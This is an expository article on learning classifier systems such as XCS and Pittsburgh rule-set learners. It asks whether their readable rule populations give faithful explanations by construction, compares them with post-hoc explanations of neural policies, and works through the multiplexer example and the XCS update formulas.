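# Rule sets from learning classifier systems as explanations that are faithful by construction, compared with post-hoc explanations of neural policies

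## Policies, learning classifier systems and two ways of explaining a decision

A learning classifier system (LCS) is a machine learning program that builds a set of IF-THEN rules from experience and makes each decision by combining the rules whose conditions fit the current input. The computer scientist John Holland introduced the idea in 1976, and researchers have since used such systems to control simulated agents, classify data and approximate functions. Many of these researchers present the method as a form of explainable AI because people can read the rules behind each decision. A neural network computes its output from numerical weights rather than readable rules, so people who want a reason for one of its decisions usually apply a separate procedure to the network after training.

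### Policies and action values

The decisions to be explained are those of an agent, a program that acts in an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action. It then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from these rewards by trial and error.

A grid with two rows and three columns illustrates the parts. The agent starts in the top left cell and can step up, down, left or right. The bottom right cell is the goal and the bottom middle cell is a hole. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0. The episode ends when the agent enters the goal or the hole.

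A policy is the function by which the agent chooses an action in each state, written π: S → A, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. A good policy for this grid goes right from the top left and top middle cells, down from the top right cell, and up from the bottom left cell. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2022), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, judge a policy by its return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

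G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the route right, right, down gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81.

The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. Under the policy above, going right from the top middle cell is worth 0.9. Going left is worth 0.729, since the agent has to come back, and going down is worth 0 because of the hole. An agent that knows the action values of the best policy can act well by choosing the highest-valued action in each state.

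A table of these numbers is enough for six cells. Most problems have far too many states for a table, so the learner needs a more compact way to represent the function. One option is a neural network, which takes the state as numbers and computes an action or a set of action values. A policy computed this way is a neural policy. Another option is a set of rules. The rule "IF the row is the top one and the column is the first or second, THEN go right" covers two states of the grid at once. Bishop and colleagues evolved rules like this, with a range for each coordinate, in FrozenLake. In this family of grid environments, rewards are sparse, the way to the goal can be long, and a move may not have its intended result. They describe deep learning solutions to such tasks as inherently opaque, and count readable rules among the main attractions of an LCS.

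### From CS-1 to XCS

A rule in an LCS consists of a condition on the input, an action and some learned statistics. The "classifier" in the name is the field's older word for such a rule. A learning procedure uses the reward that follows a decision to adjust the statistics of the rules that took part in it. A genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining and mutating existing ones, which it selects by their fitness, a learned quality score. The new rules replace others in the population.

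*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces the field from Holland's proposal to the systems now in use. Holland and Judith Reitman published the first implementation, CS-1, in 1978 and tested it on a maze with seven locations and two actions. The agent started in the middle and had to keep moving in one direction until it reached the end, and an internal value determined which end was correct. Two rules were enough, one for all the locations to the left and one for all those to the right. After learning this maze, CS-1 learned a larger one faster than it did from scratch. However, the genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with copies of a single rule. CS-1 kept both rules only because Holland and Reitman ran the algorithm separately on the rules for each action.

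In 1980 Holland replaced the design with a more ambitious one, in which rules passed credit back along the chain of decisions that had led to a reward. The new design was complicated, other researchers struggled to get the behavior Holland had intended, and interest faded. Stewart Wilson revived the field by simplifying the design. His ZCS of 1994 removed many of Holland's mechanisms, and his XCS of 1995 became the most studied LCS.

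XCS differs from its predecessors mainly in how it defines fitness. In Holland's standard design and in ZCS, a rule gained fitness by leading to high reward, whereas in XCS it gains fitness by predicting reward accurately, whatever the amount. A rule that reliably leads to no reward can therefore be as fit as one that reliably leads to full reward, and XCS is designed to learn the value of every action in every state, including bad actions. To choose an action, it estimates each action's value from the predictions of the matching rules, giving fitter rules more weight, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

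*Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent restatement of XCS by Pier Luca Lanzi and Daniele Loiacono that makes it easier to compare with neural networks. Lanzi and Loiacono treat XCS as an approximator of action values with three operations: setting up the system, returning the action values for a given state, and updating the matching rules for a chosen action. A neural network can fill the same role in a reinforcement learning program, so rules and weights are two ways of representing the same kind of function.

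XCS also favors general rules, which matters for readability. Wilson argued that when two rules recommend the same action and predict reward equally well, the one with the broader condition should displace the other over time. The genetic algorithm picks parents from among the rules that have just matched, so the broader rule, which matches more often, also reproduces more often, while deletion draws on the whole population. Tim Kovacs extended this into the hypothesis that XCS can arrive at a complete, accurate and maximally general description of a problem. Bull reports that a formal analysis in 2004 gave Wilson's argument its first theoretical support, in simple settings such as random Boolean functions.

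### Michigan and Pittsburgh systems

CS-1, ZCS and XCS are Michigan systems, named after Holland's university. In a Michigan system, the genetic algorithm works on single rules, and the whole population is the solution. A Pittsburgh system works on complete rule sets, each a candidate solution, and keeps the best one. In *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search*, Smith (1983) tested an early Pittsburgh system on poker betting. It performed about as well as an earlier program that depended on considerable built-in knowledge of the game.

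The difference affects what a reader of the rules sees. At the end of training, a Michigan population contains both well-tested rules and recent offspring that have hardly been used, and all of them are part of the model. A Pittsburgh system scores each rule set as a whole, so it can favor sets that are short as well as successful. The rules can also be very simple to apply, as in one of the two Pittsburgh systems that Bishop and colleagues built, where they form an ordered list and the first matching rule alone determines the action.

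Their other system, which also learns a strength for each rule, outperformed XCS, using fewer rules, when the outcomes of moves were highly uncertain. It needed more computation, a persistent problem for the Pittsburgh approach because the program may have to play an entire game to score a single rule set. Partly for that reason, most work on LCSs in reinforcement learning uses Michigan systems, so any general claim about the readability of LCS policies has to hold for Michigan populations.

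### The 6-bit multiplexer

The multiplexer is a standard test problem for these systems and is small enough to work through by hand. The input is a string of six bits, A1 A0 D0 D1 D2 D3. The two address bits, A1 and A0, form a binary number from 0 to 3, and the correct output is the value of the data bit with that number. For the input 100010, the address is 10, or 2 in decimal, so the output is D2, which is 1. For 000111, the address is 00, so the output is D0, which is 0. Each input is a separate one-step problem in which the state is the input, the action is the answer, and the reward comes immediately.

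LCS researchers write conditions with three symbols: 0, 1 and #, where # means "any value". The rule

001### → 1

applies when A1 = 0, A0 = 0 and D0 = 1, and its action is the answer 1. The three remaining bits can take any value, so the rule covers 2³ = 8 of the 64 possible inputs. It is correct on all of them. Eight rules of this form give the whole function:

| Address | Bit selected | Rule when that bit is 0 | Rule when that bit is 1 |
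|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | D0 | 000### → 0 | 001### → 1 |
| 01 | D1 | 01#0## → 0 | 01#1## → 1 |
| 10 | D2 | 10##0# → 0 | 10##1# → 1 |
| 11 | D3 | 11###0 → 0 | 11###1 → 1 |

No two of these rules overlap, and together they cover all 64 inputs.

XCS needs twice as many rules because it represents the expected reward for both correct and wrong answers. Butz, Goldberg and colleagues explain this in *Problem Solution Sustenance in XCS*, where the usual reward in such experiments is 1000 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. XCS therefore keeps both 001### → 1, which predicts 1000, and 001### → 0, which predicts 0. The ideal XCS rule set for a multiplexer with k address bits has 2^(k+2) rules, which makes 16 for the 6-bit problem (k = 2) and 32 for the 11-bit problem (k = 3). The rule 001### → 0 is accurate because it correctly predicts a reward of 0, but someone who reads its arrow as advice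 would get the wrong answer every time. Only the predicted reward shows that the rule describes an answer to avoid.

XCS can find the ideal set with an extra stage after training. Butz and colleagues trained it on the 11-bit multiplexer with populations of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 rules, counting copies. They then ran 50,000 more steps with crossover and mutation switched off, so that the genetic algorithm could copy and delete rules but not create new ones. In the vast majority of runs, the final population contained exactly the 32 rules required. Judging by the counts, rules outside the 32 remained when they skipped this stage.

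A leftover rule can still be correct. In the 6-bit problem, 0#00## → 0 leaves one address bit open but is correct on all eight inputs it covers, because D0 and D1 are both 0. It is redundant because 000### → 0 and 01#0## → 0 already cover those inputs. A population can thus give the right answer on every input and still contain redundant rules that are not in the table above.

### Showing the rules, or explaining the network afterwards

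Suppose an XCS with the ideal 16 rules receives the input 001010. Two rules match, 001### → 1 with a prediction of 1000 and 001### → 0 with a prediction of 0, and the system outputs 1. Those two rules can serve as the explanation. A reader can see from them that the system used A1, A0 and D0, and that the other three bits could have had any value without changing which rules matched.

A neural network that has learned the same function would also output 1, but its weights do not directly show which bits mattered. A typical remedy is to run a second procedure that scores each of the six bits for its influence on the output. If D2 scores high, either the procedure has misdescribed the network, or the network does use D2 and reaches the right answer by a roundabout route. Knowing the multiplexer function is not enough to tell which is true, because the question is how this particular network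 computes it.

In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) distinguish transparent models, whose own structure lets people follow their decisions, from models that need post-hoc methods, such as visualization or conversion into a simpler model. They class LCSs as transparent, but with reservations. A population may hold too many rules, conditions may be non-linear functions instead of readable ranges, and in some systems the THEN part of a rule is a small neural network. For such cases they suggest changing the design of the LCS or applying post-hoc methods to it, which somewhat weakens the idea that a rule-based system explains itself.

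How much of this matters depends on what people want explained. Heider and colleagues were preparing a system to help operators of plastics machinery choose settings, and drew up seven questions for the people concerned. One was how many rules a model may contain before it is too large. They noted that someone asking about a specific decision may prefer to see only the rules that matched, not the full set. For the multiplexer that means 2 rules instead of 16. But an operator who wants to know what the machine will do on inputs nobody has seen yet is asking about the policy, and two rules are not enough to answer that.

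IF-THEN rules do not make an explanation transparent on their own. Schönberner and colleagues describe a system called Exanna in which one program learns action values and selects the actions, while an XCS running beside it generates rationales for them. The XCS rules are readable, but because they do not select the actions, they are post-hoc explanations of the program that does, and they can be wrong about it just as influence scores can be wrong about a neural network.

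The argument for treating an LCS as an explanation of its own behavior is therefore that the system acts by consulting its rules and the explanation consists of those same rules, so the explanation cannot misreport how the system acts. If this argument holds, the explanation is guaranteed in advance to be faithful, which no post-hoc explanation of a neural policy is. The open questions are how much the argument guarantees, whether explanations of neural policies are unreliable enough in practice for the guarantee to matter, and how useful it is once the population of rules has grown too large for anyone to read.

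## What faithfulness means, and what "by construction" guarantees

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Two other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model make the same decision. It applies to explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as a small decision tree built to imitate a network. Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict what the model will do.

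An invented case separates the four. A bank's neural network refuses a loan, almost entirely because of the applicant's postcode. The bank could offer any of these explanations:

- A letter that blames the applicant's income, written by a text generator trained on loan officers' letters. It is plausible, but income had little to do with the refusal, and anyone who relied on the letter would predict other decisions badly.
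- Several thousand conditions on telephone numbers, which agree with the network on 98% of applications because telephone numbers go with postcodes. They have high fidelity. But the network never receives the telephone number, and the conditions are too many and too odd to convince anyone or help anyone predict.
- Ten earlier applications with their outcomes. A loan officer who studies them learns to predict the network's decisions, but the list gives no reason for any of them and cannot decide a new application by itself.
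- A correct record of the values inside the network during this one decision. It is faithful, but it means nothing to the applicant and does not determine what the network would do with another application.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge believes it. They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. In their example, a system highlights meaningful words at random when the model is right and punctuation at random when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model works.

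Some researchers test faithfulness differently. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models that explain their own answers, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. The ten earlier applications would pass that test. This may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict the network, but an applicant who suspects that the bank used postcodes needs to know how the network produced its decision.

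### How researchers test for faithfulness

Nobody has an agreed way to write down a model's "reasoning process" and compare an explanation with it. Researchers therefore test for properties that they expect a faithful explanation to have, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method fails if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that makes decisions also fails if its decisions differ from the model's, which is a test of fidelity.
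- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with the same outcome.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. This supports tests that erase the parts an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes.

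Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and the 6-bit multiplexer violates all three. Two XCS populations can answer all 64 inputs identically even though only one of them contains the redundant rule 0#00## → 0. The inputs 000000 and 010000 differ in one bit and both have the answer 0, but the ideal rule set uses 000### → 0 for the first and 01#0## → 0 for the second, and these rules depend on different data bits. Finally, D0 decides the answer when the address is 00 and is irrelevant otherwise, so its contribution depends on the address bits. Under these assumptions, the rules would count as an unfaithful explanation of the system that runs on them, so a failed test of this kind is weak evidence on its own.

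Later measures can also disagree with each other. Sufficiency measures how well the model's score holds up when only the highlighted words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed. Suppose a network rates a film review as negative because it contains "awful" and "dreadful", either of which would be enough. An explanation that highlights only "awful" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so there must be a definite claim to check, and that a list of highlighted words is not one. The list could mean that the words were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them. A rule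 is more definite because it specifies the inputs it applies to, an action and a predicted reward.

Jacovi and Goldberg make no exception for models described as inherently interpretable. They call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and give attention as an example. Attention assigns a weight to each word when a network combines information from a text. Researchers took these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later studies cast doubt on it. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that by the time the network applies the weights, its representation of each word may already contain information from all the others. A high weight at one word therefore does not show that this word mattered, even though the weights are part of the computation.

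Jacovi and Goldberg also call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation that approximates a model loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and critics can nearly always find a counterexample. They would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. This argument applies to a shortened rule population but not to a complete one, which is not an approximation of the LCS that uses it.

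### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin argues that people who cannot tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

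A surrogate can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race in the available data, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of these predictions, and defendants might then be told that race was the reason, although the model never used it. In Rudin's view, the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. It fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

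Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start whenever the stakes are high. Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues, this need not reduce accuracy on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin cites a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

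In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) also prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they argue that some problems need a complex model, and that post-hoc explanations are then the best available way to understand it. The disagreement is largely about how often hard problems have simple solutions.

Rudin's argument covers only rule sets simple enough for people to understand. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to make it useful to people, often by keeping it sparse, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Rudin also defines a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend as a black box, so a large enough rule population is a black box too.

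### The argument for a rule population

Researchers who work on LCSs make a similar case for their own systems. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) calls an LCS highly interpretable because people can trace its predictions back to specific rules. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. An explanation identical to the decision procedure cannot misreport it.
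2. The rule population, with its statistics and its method of combining rules, is that procedure.
3. The person relying on the explanation receives that procedure.

So the person has a faithful explanation.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. A procedure and an exact copy of it follow the same steps and reach the same result when given the same input. People can still draw false conclusions from the copy, as happened with a design for classifying text.

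In that design, one program selects a snippet of the text and a separate classifier sees only the snippet. Jain and colleagues call the snippet faithful by construction, however complex the classifier is, because no other words could have affected its output. This guarantees which words the classifier received, but not how it used them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that readers also assume the classifier relied on what the words mean. The selecting program could instead make the decision itself and signal it through its selection, for example by choosing words from the start of the text for one class and from the end for another.

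Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether such a code was possible by training another model to guess the decision from the pattern of selected positions alone. On news articles with four topics, where chance is 25%, this model guessed correctly 35% to 42% of the time for the three systems tested. Nothing in the design prevented the classifiers from using the pattern, though this result does not prove that they did.

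Readers of XCS rules can make a similar mistake. Someone who overlooks the predicted reward of the rule 001### → 0 and takes the rule as advice will believe something false, even though the rule is an exact copy of part of the system.

### Why identity is not enough

Premise 1 also gives no reason to prefer rules. A neural network's weights and operations are identical to the network, just as an LCS's rules are identical to the LCS. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) accepts that revealing every operation and parameter always gives a perfectly complete explanation of a network. But ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single image, so a complete explanation of this kind is useless to a human reader.

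If rules are better than this, the reason must be something other than the explanation being identical to the policy. Three properties seem necessary: each part has meaning on its own, the inputs have names people understand, and a person can trace a decision by hand.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, consider a small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. It has only 336 connections, so a patient person could work through a decision with pencil and paper and get the correct result, but the intermediate numbers would not stand for anything. Merry and colleagues calculate that there are about 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose a subset of the connections. Because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the structure doesn't show which subsets do something a person could describe.

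A rule is harder to interpret when its inputs lack meaningful names. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) gives a rule that an LCS learned from chemical measurements: IF alkalinity of ash is between 28.35 and 28.66 and nonflavanoid phenols are between 0.240 and 0.660, THEN class 1. A chemist can consider whether this rule makes sense. If the inputs were called x₄ and x₈, the rule would be just as exact, but the chemist would learn almost nothing from it.

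A linear regression with 10,000 inputs lacks the third property. Each coefficient has a plain meaning, but nobody can follow the sum. Merry and colleagues conclude that an explanation must cover how the parts combine as well as the parts themselves. It is true that the regression adds up all 10,000 contributions, but this explains very little. It is more informative to say that exactly one path through a decision tree applies to each input.

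An XCS with the 16 ideal multiplexer rules is like the tree, since only one rule for each answer matches any input. In other populations, many rules may match. Saying that "the system averages their predictions, giving fitter rules more weight" is then about as informative as the statement about the regression. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes a related problem in models that add up the effects of readable rules. When overlapping rules have opposite effects, no single rule gives the model's conclusion.

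*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts these issues into three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable in Lipton's sense if a person can take in the whole model and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is a property of the model, whereas simulatability as defined earlier depends on what someone can predict from an explanation. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure, for example because they can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Lipton also notes that following one decision can take much less work than the size of the model suggests, which matters for an LCS because the match set may be much smaller than the population.

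| Kind of transparency | XCS with 16 multiplexer rules | XCS with thousands of rules | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable as a whole | Yes | No | No |
| One decision can be followed by hand | Yes, from two rules | Only if few rules match | No |
| Decomposable | Yes | Rule by rule, if the inputs have clear meanings | Mostly not |
| Algorithmically transparent | Only partly | Only partly | No |

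LCSs share the weakness in the last row with neural networks. Their genetic algorithm changes rules at random, and theory about what XCS converges to covers mainly simple settings. How a model does on the other rows depends largely on its size. Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable, and observes that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

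Engineers can also build some of the missing properties into neural networks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that computes the score of each possible output as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder. The breakdown is exact because the model computes the score this way, but the concept names may be incomplete. For example, a concept labeled "sports" might also encode information about gender. A rule about a measured quantity, such as alkalinity, avoids this problem because its condition refers directly to the input.

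Anyone who can run a neural policy can get exact answers about single cases. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes tools that change the state, run the policy on the result and report the action. The statement "in state s′, the policy takes action a" is true exactly when a = π(s′). But each run gives the action for only one state. In the ideal multiplexer set, the rule 001### → 1 and its predicted reward determine the action for eight inputs at once, and a rule with ranges over continuous measurements can cover more states than anyone could ever run. The advantage of rules over weights is therefore that they can be both exact and general in terms people understand, provided that overlapping rules do not change the outcome.

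### A faithful explanation of a mistaken model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, even if the model is wrong about the world. Lipton describes a model that learned from medical data that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true of the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

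A rule reading "IF the patient has asthma, THEN the risk is lower" would describe such a model faithfully and still be dangerous to follow. Its advantage is that a doctor could read it and object, using medical knowledge that the rule does not supply. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that the reason to believe a model's predictions is how well they have matched the phenomenon, not how the model is organized internally. Likewise, an agent's predicted reward of 1000 reflects what XCS has learned, and the environment may no longer give that reward.

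### What the other premises depend on

Premise 2 requires the rule population to be the decision procedure. This is not true of Exanna, because its XCS rules do not select the actions. For XCS itself, the answer depends on how the system turns the predictions of matching rules into an action, and on how much of that calculation someone can recover from the rules and their statistics.

Premise 3 requires the person to receive the whole procedure, which becomes harder as the population grows. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026), which introduces a new LCS, warns that people cannot directly read a population of about 1,000 rules or more. Developers can display only the match set or remove rules until the population is small enough to read. How often premise 3 holds therefore depends on the size of trained populations, how many rules people can follow and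 how closely the displayed rules correspond to the ones in use.

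## How a rule population chooses an action, and what its statistics report

A reader can easily check whether the rule population in XCS is the decision procedure, because a decision takes one pass through the rules and a little arithmetic. Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, give the whole procedure in pseudocode.

### One decision in XCS

When XCS receives a state s, it takes four steps:

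1. It collects every rule whose condition is true of s. These rules form the match set.
2. It groups the match set by action.
3. It computes a value for each action a, the mean of the predictions of the matching rules for a, with more weight for fitter rules:

   Q̂(s, a) = Σ Fₖpₖ / Σ Fₖ

   Here pₖ is the predicted reward of rule k and Fₖ is its fitness.
4. It takes the action with the highest value.

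Suppose that three rules match:

| Rule | Action | Predicted reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | left | 900 | 0.8 |
| L2 | left | 300 | 0.6 |
| R1 | right | 700 | 0.3 |

The value of going left is (0.8 × 900 + 0.6 × 300) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 900 / 1.4 ≈ 642.9. The value of going right is (0.3 × 700) / 0.3 = 700. XCS therefore goes right, although L1, a rule for left, has both the highest fitness and the highest predicted reward. Someone shown only L1, as the strongest rule, would expect the agent to go left.

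XCS goes right because of L2, which is itself a rule for left. Without L2, XCS would predict a payoff of 900 for left and choose it. A display of only the rules for the chosen action would include R1 but omit L2.

R1's fitness has no effect on this choice. R1 is the only matching rule for right, so its fitness cancels out, and the estimated payoff for right is 700 whether the fitness is 0.3 or 0.003. Fitness only weights the rules for the same action against each other, so XCS does not lower its estimate for an action when all the rules supporting it are unfit.

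A small change in L2's fitness, by contrast, can change the action. The two actions tie when that fitness is 0.4. At 0.38, left is worth 706.8 and the agent goes left, while at 0.42, left is worth 693.4 and the agent goes right. A table rounded to one decimal place would show 0.4 for both, so an exact explanation needs the stored numbers.

The four steps describe XCS when it acts on what it has learned, but during training it also explores. In some episodes of Bishop and colleagues' experiments, XCS chose a random action half the time. The rules do not explain a random action, so the premise that the population is the decision procedure holds only when exploration is off.

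### What a rule, a match set and a population explain

A single rule describes its own part in the calculation exactly. Its condition determines when it takes part, and its prediction and fitness are the numbers it contributes. L1 shows that one of the estimates for going left was 900, but it does not by itself determine the value of going left or the action chosen.

The match set and the formula together explain one decision exactly. Anyone who has the three rules above can recompute both values, confirm the choice and find which changes would reverse it. The rest of the population, however large, contributed nothing to this decision. But the match set does not determine what happens in the next state, where other rules may match.

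Only the population explains the policy, because it contains the match set for every state. If XCS keeps learning while it acts, this explanation is exact only for the population at a given moment, because XCS changes some of the statistics after every step and its genetic algorithm adds and deletes rules. To explain a past decision, an engineer therefore needs a copy of the population from when XCS made it.

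### The same rules under other methods

The procedure for choosing an action includes the formula as well as the rules. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), a simulation study of interacting agents, describes a version of XCS that scores each action by a sum instead of a mean. Each matching rule adds its fitness times its predicted reward times its numerosity, the number of copies the rule stands for. If every rule in the example has one copy, left scores 900 and right scores 210, so this version chooses left. If R1 has five copies, right scores 1,050, so it chooses right.

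Even specialists can describe this step imprecisely. Stein and colleagues write in their prose that XCS chooses the action with the highest "fitness-weighted prediction sum", but their pseudocode divides this sum by the total fitness. Someone who followed the prose would choose the wrong action in the example, even with the correct rules.

The two Pittsburgh systems of Bishop and colleagues are simpler to explain because a single rule determines each action. In PPL-DL, which uses an ordered list, this is the first rule that matches, so the system goes left if L1 comes first and right if R1 does. The rules need no statistics, but a rule's meaning depends on its position. The seventh rule, for example, applies only when its own condition is true and the six conditions above it are false, so it can be misleading when read alone.

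PPL-ST gives each rule a strength:

strength = predicted payoff − standard deviation of the payoff

PPL-ST scores each action by its strongest matching rule and takes the action with the highest score. If the standard deviations are 300 for L1 and 50 for the other two rules, the strengths are 600 for L1, 250 for L2 and 650 for R1, so PPL-ST goes right. If L1's standard deviation were 100, its strength would be 800 and PPL-ST would go left. L2 makes no difference in either case. An explanation of the decision need only show the winning rule and establish that no matching rule for another action is stronger.

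When no rule matches, both PPL systems return a null action, meaning that they have no answer, instead of creating a new rule as XCS does in training. Bishop and colleagues gave a rule set a performance score of zero if it returned a null action during testing.

Schönberner and colleagues give a general formula that covers most rule-based systems of this family:

f̂(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) γₖ f̂ₖ(x)

The sum runs over all the rules. Here mₖ(x) is 1 if rule k matches the input x and 0 otherwise, f̂ₖ(x) is the rule's own output, and γₖ is its mixing weight. The weights of the matching rules usually add to 1. In fuzzy systems, where a condition can be partly true, mₖ(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

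XCS uses this formula once for each action, counting only the rules for that action, and takes the maximum. For the action left, the rules' outputs are 900 and 300 and their weights are 0.8/1.4 = 0.571 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.429, which again gives 642.9. PPL-DL also fits the formula if the first matching rule gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0.

In the formula, a rule's weight depends on which other rules match. L1 has a weight of 0.571 here, but its weight would be 1 in a state where it was the only matching rule for left. A list that gave each rule a fixed importance would therefore misdescribe XCS. Some systems need a different kind of explanation. Schönberner and colleagues mention that EVOTER, which also evolves rule sets, can be set up to carry out the actions of all matching rules, either in sequence or at once.

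### How XCS computes its statistics

The numbers attached to a rule come from training, and they differ in how they affect a decision:

| Statistic | What it measures in XCS | Effect on the choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, p | A running average of the payoff after the rule's action | Direct |
| Error, ε | A running average of the gap between prediction and payoff | Through fitness |
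| Accuracy, κ | A score between 0 and 1 that XCS computes from the error | Through fitness |
| Fitness, F | A running average of the rule's share of the accuracy among the rules beside it | Direct |
| Numerosity, n | The number of copies the rule stands for | Through fitness |
| Experience | The number of times XCS has updated the rule | None |
| Coverage | The part of the input space, or the number of observed cases, in which the condition is true | Only through whether the rule matches |

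After each action, XCS updates the matching rules for the action it took. These rules are the action set. The update depends on the payoff P, which in a one-step problem is simply the reward. XCS adds 1 to the experience of each rule in the set and then adjusts its error and prediction:

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

The learning rate β determines how far each new payoff moves the averages. Suppose R1 has a prediction of 700 and an error of 100, the payoff is 1000, and β is 0.1. The payoff exceeds the prediction by 300, so the error rises to 100 + 0.1 × (300 − 100) = 120 and the prediction rises to 700 + 0.1 × 300 = 730.

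XCS then turns the error into an accuracy:

κ = 1 if ε < ε₀

κ = α(ε/ε₀)^−ν otherwise

The threshold ε₀ is the error that XCS tolerates. Lanzi, in *Using Raw Accuracy to Estimate Classifier Fitness in XCS*, gives 0.1 and 5 as the usual values of α and ν. With these values and a threshold of 10, a rule with an error of 5 has an accuracy of 1. At an error of 10 the accuracy drops to 0.1, and at 20 it is 0.1 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.003. Above the threshold, each doubling of the error divides the accuracy by 32.

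Finally, XCS computes each rule's share of the accuracy in the action set, counting copies, and moves the rule's fitness toward that share:

κ′ = κn / Σ κᵢnᵢ

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

Suppose an action set has two rules. Rule A has an error of 5 and one copy, so κn = 1. Rule B has an error of 20 and ten copies, so κn = 0.031. Their shares are 0.970 and 0.030. If both start with a fitness of 0.5 and β is 0.1, A's fitness rises to 0.547 and B's falls to 0.453. Bull adds that XCS uses a plain average of the shares for a rule's first 1/β fitness updates (ten here), so the rule's early results count for more.

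The shares in an action set always add up to 1. In the left/right example, L1 and L2 have a combined fitness of 1.4, so they must have gained some of it in states where only one of them matched. XCS still uses their individual fitness values to weigh them against each other in the present state.

### Why the accuracy formula has this form

*Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) traces how the accuracy formula developed. Wilson began with a step function that gave every rule above the error threshold the same low accuracy. The genetic algorithm therefore had little guidance on which inaccurate rules were better, so Wilson switched to an exponential function for the original XCS paper.

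The exponential function worked poorly on tasks that take many steps. Far from the goal, discounting makes both the predicted rewards and their errors small, and the exponential assigned nearly the same accuracy to two small errors even if one was twice the other. Wilson therefore adopted the power function, in which doubling an error above the threshold reduces accuracy by the same factor whether the error is large or small.

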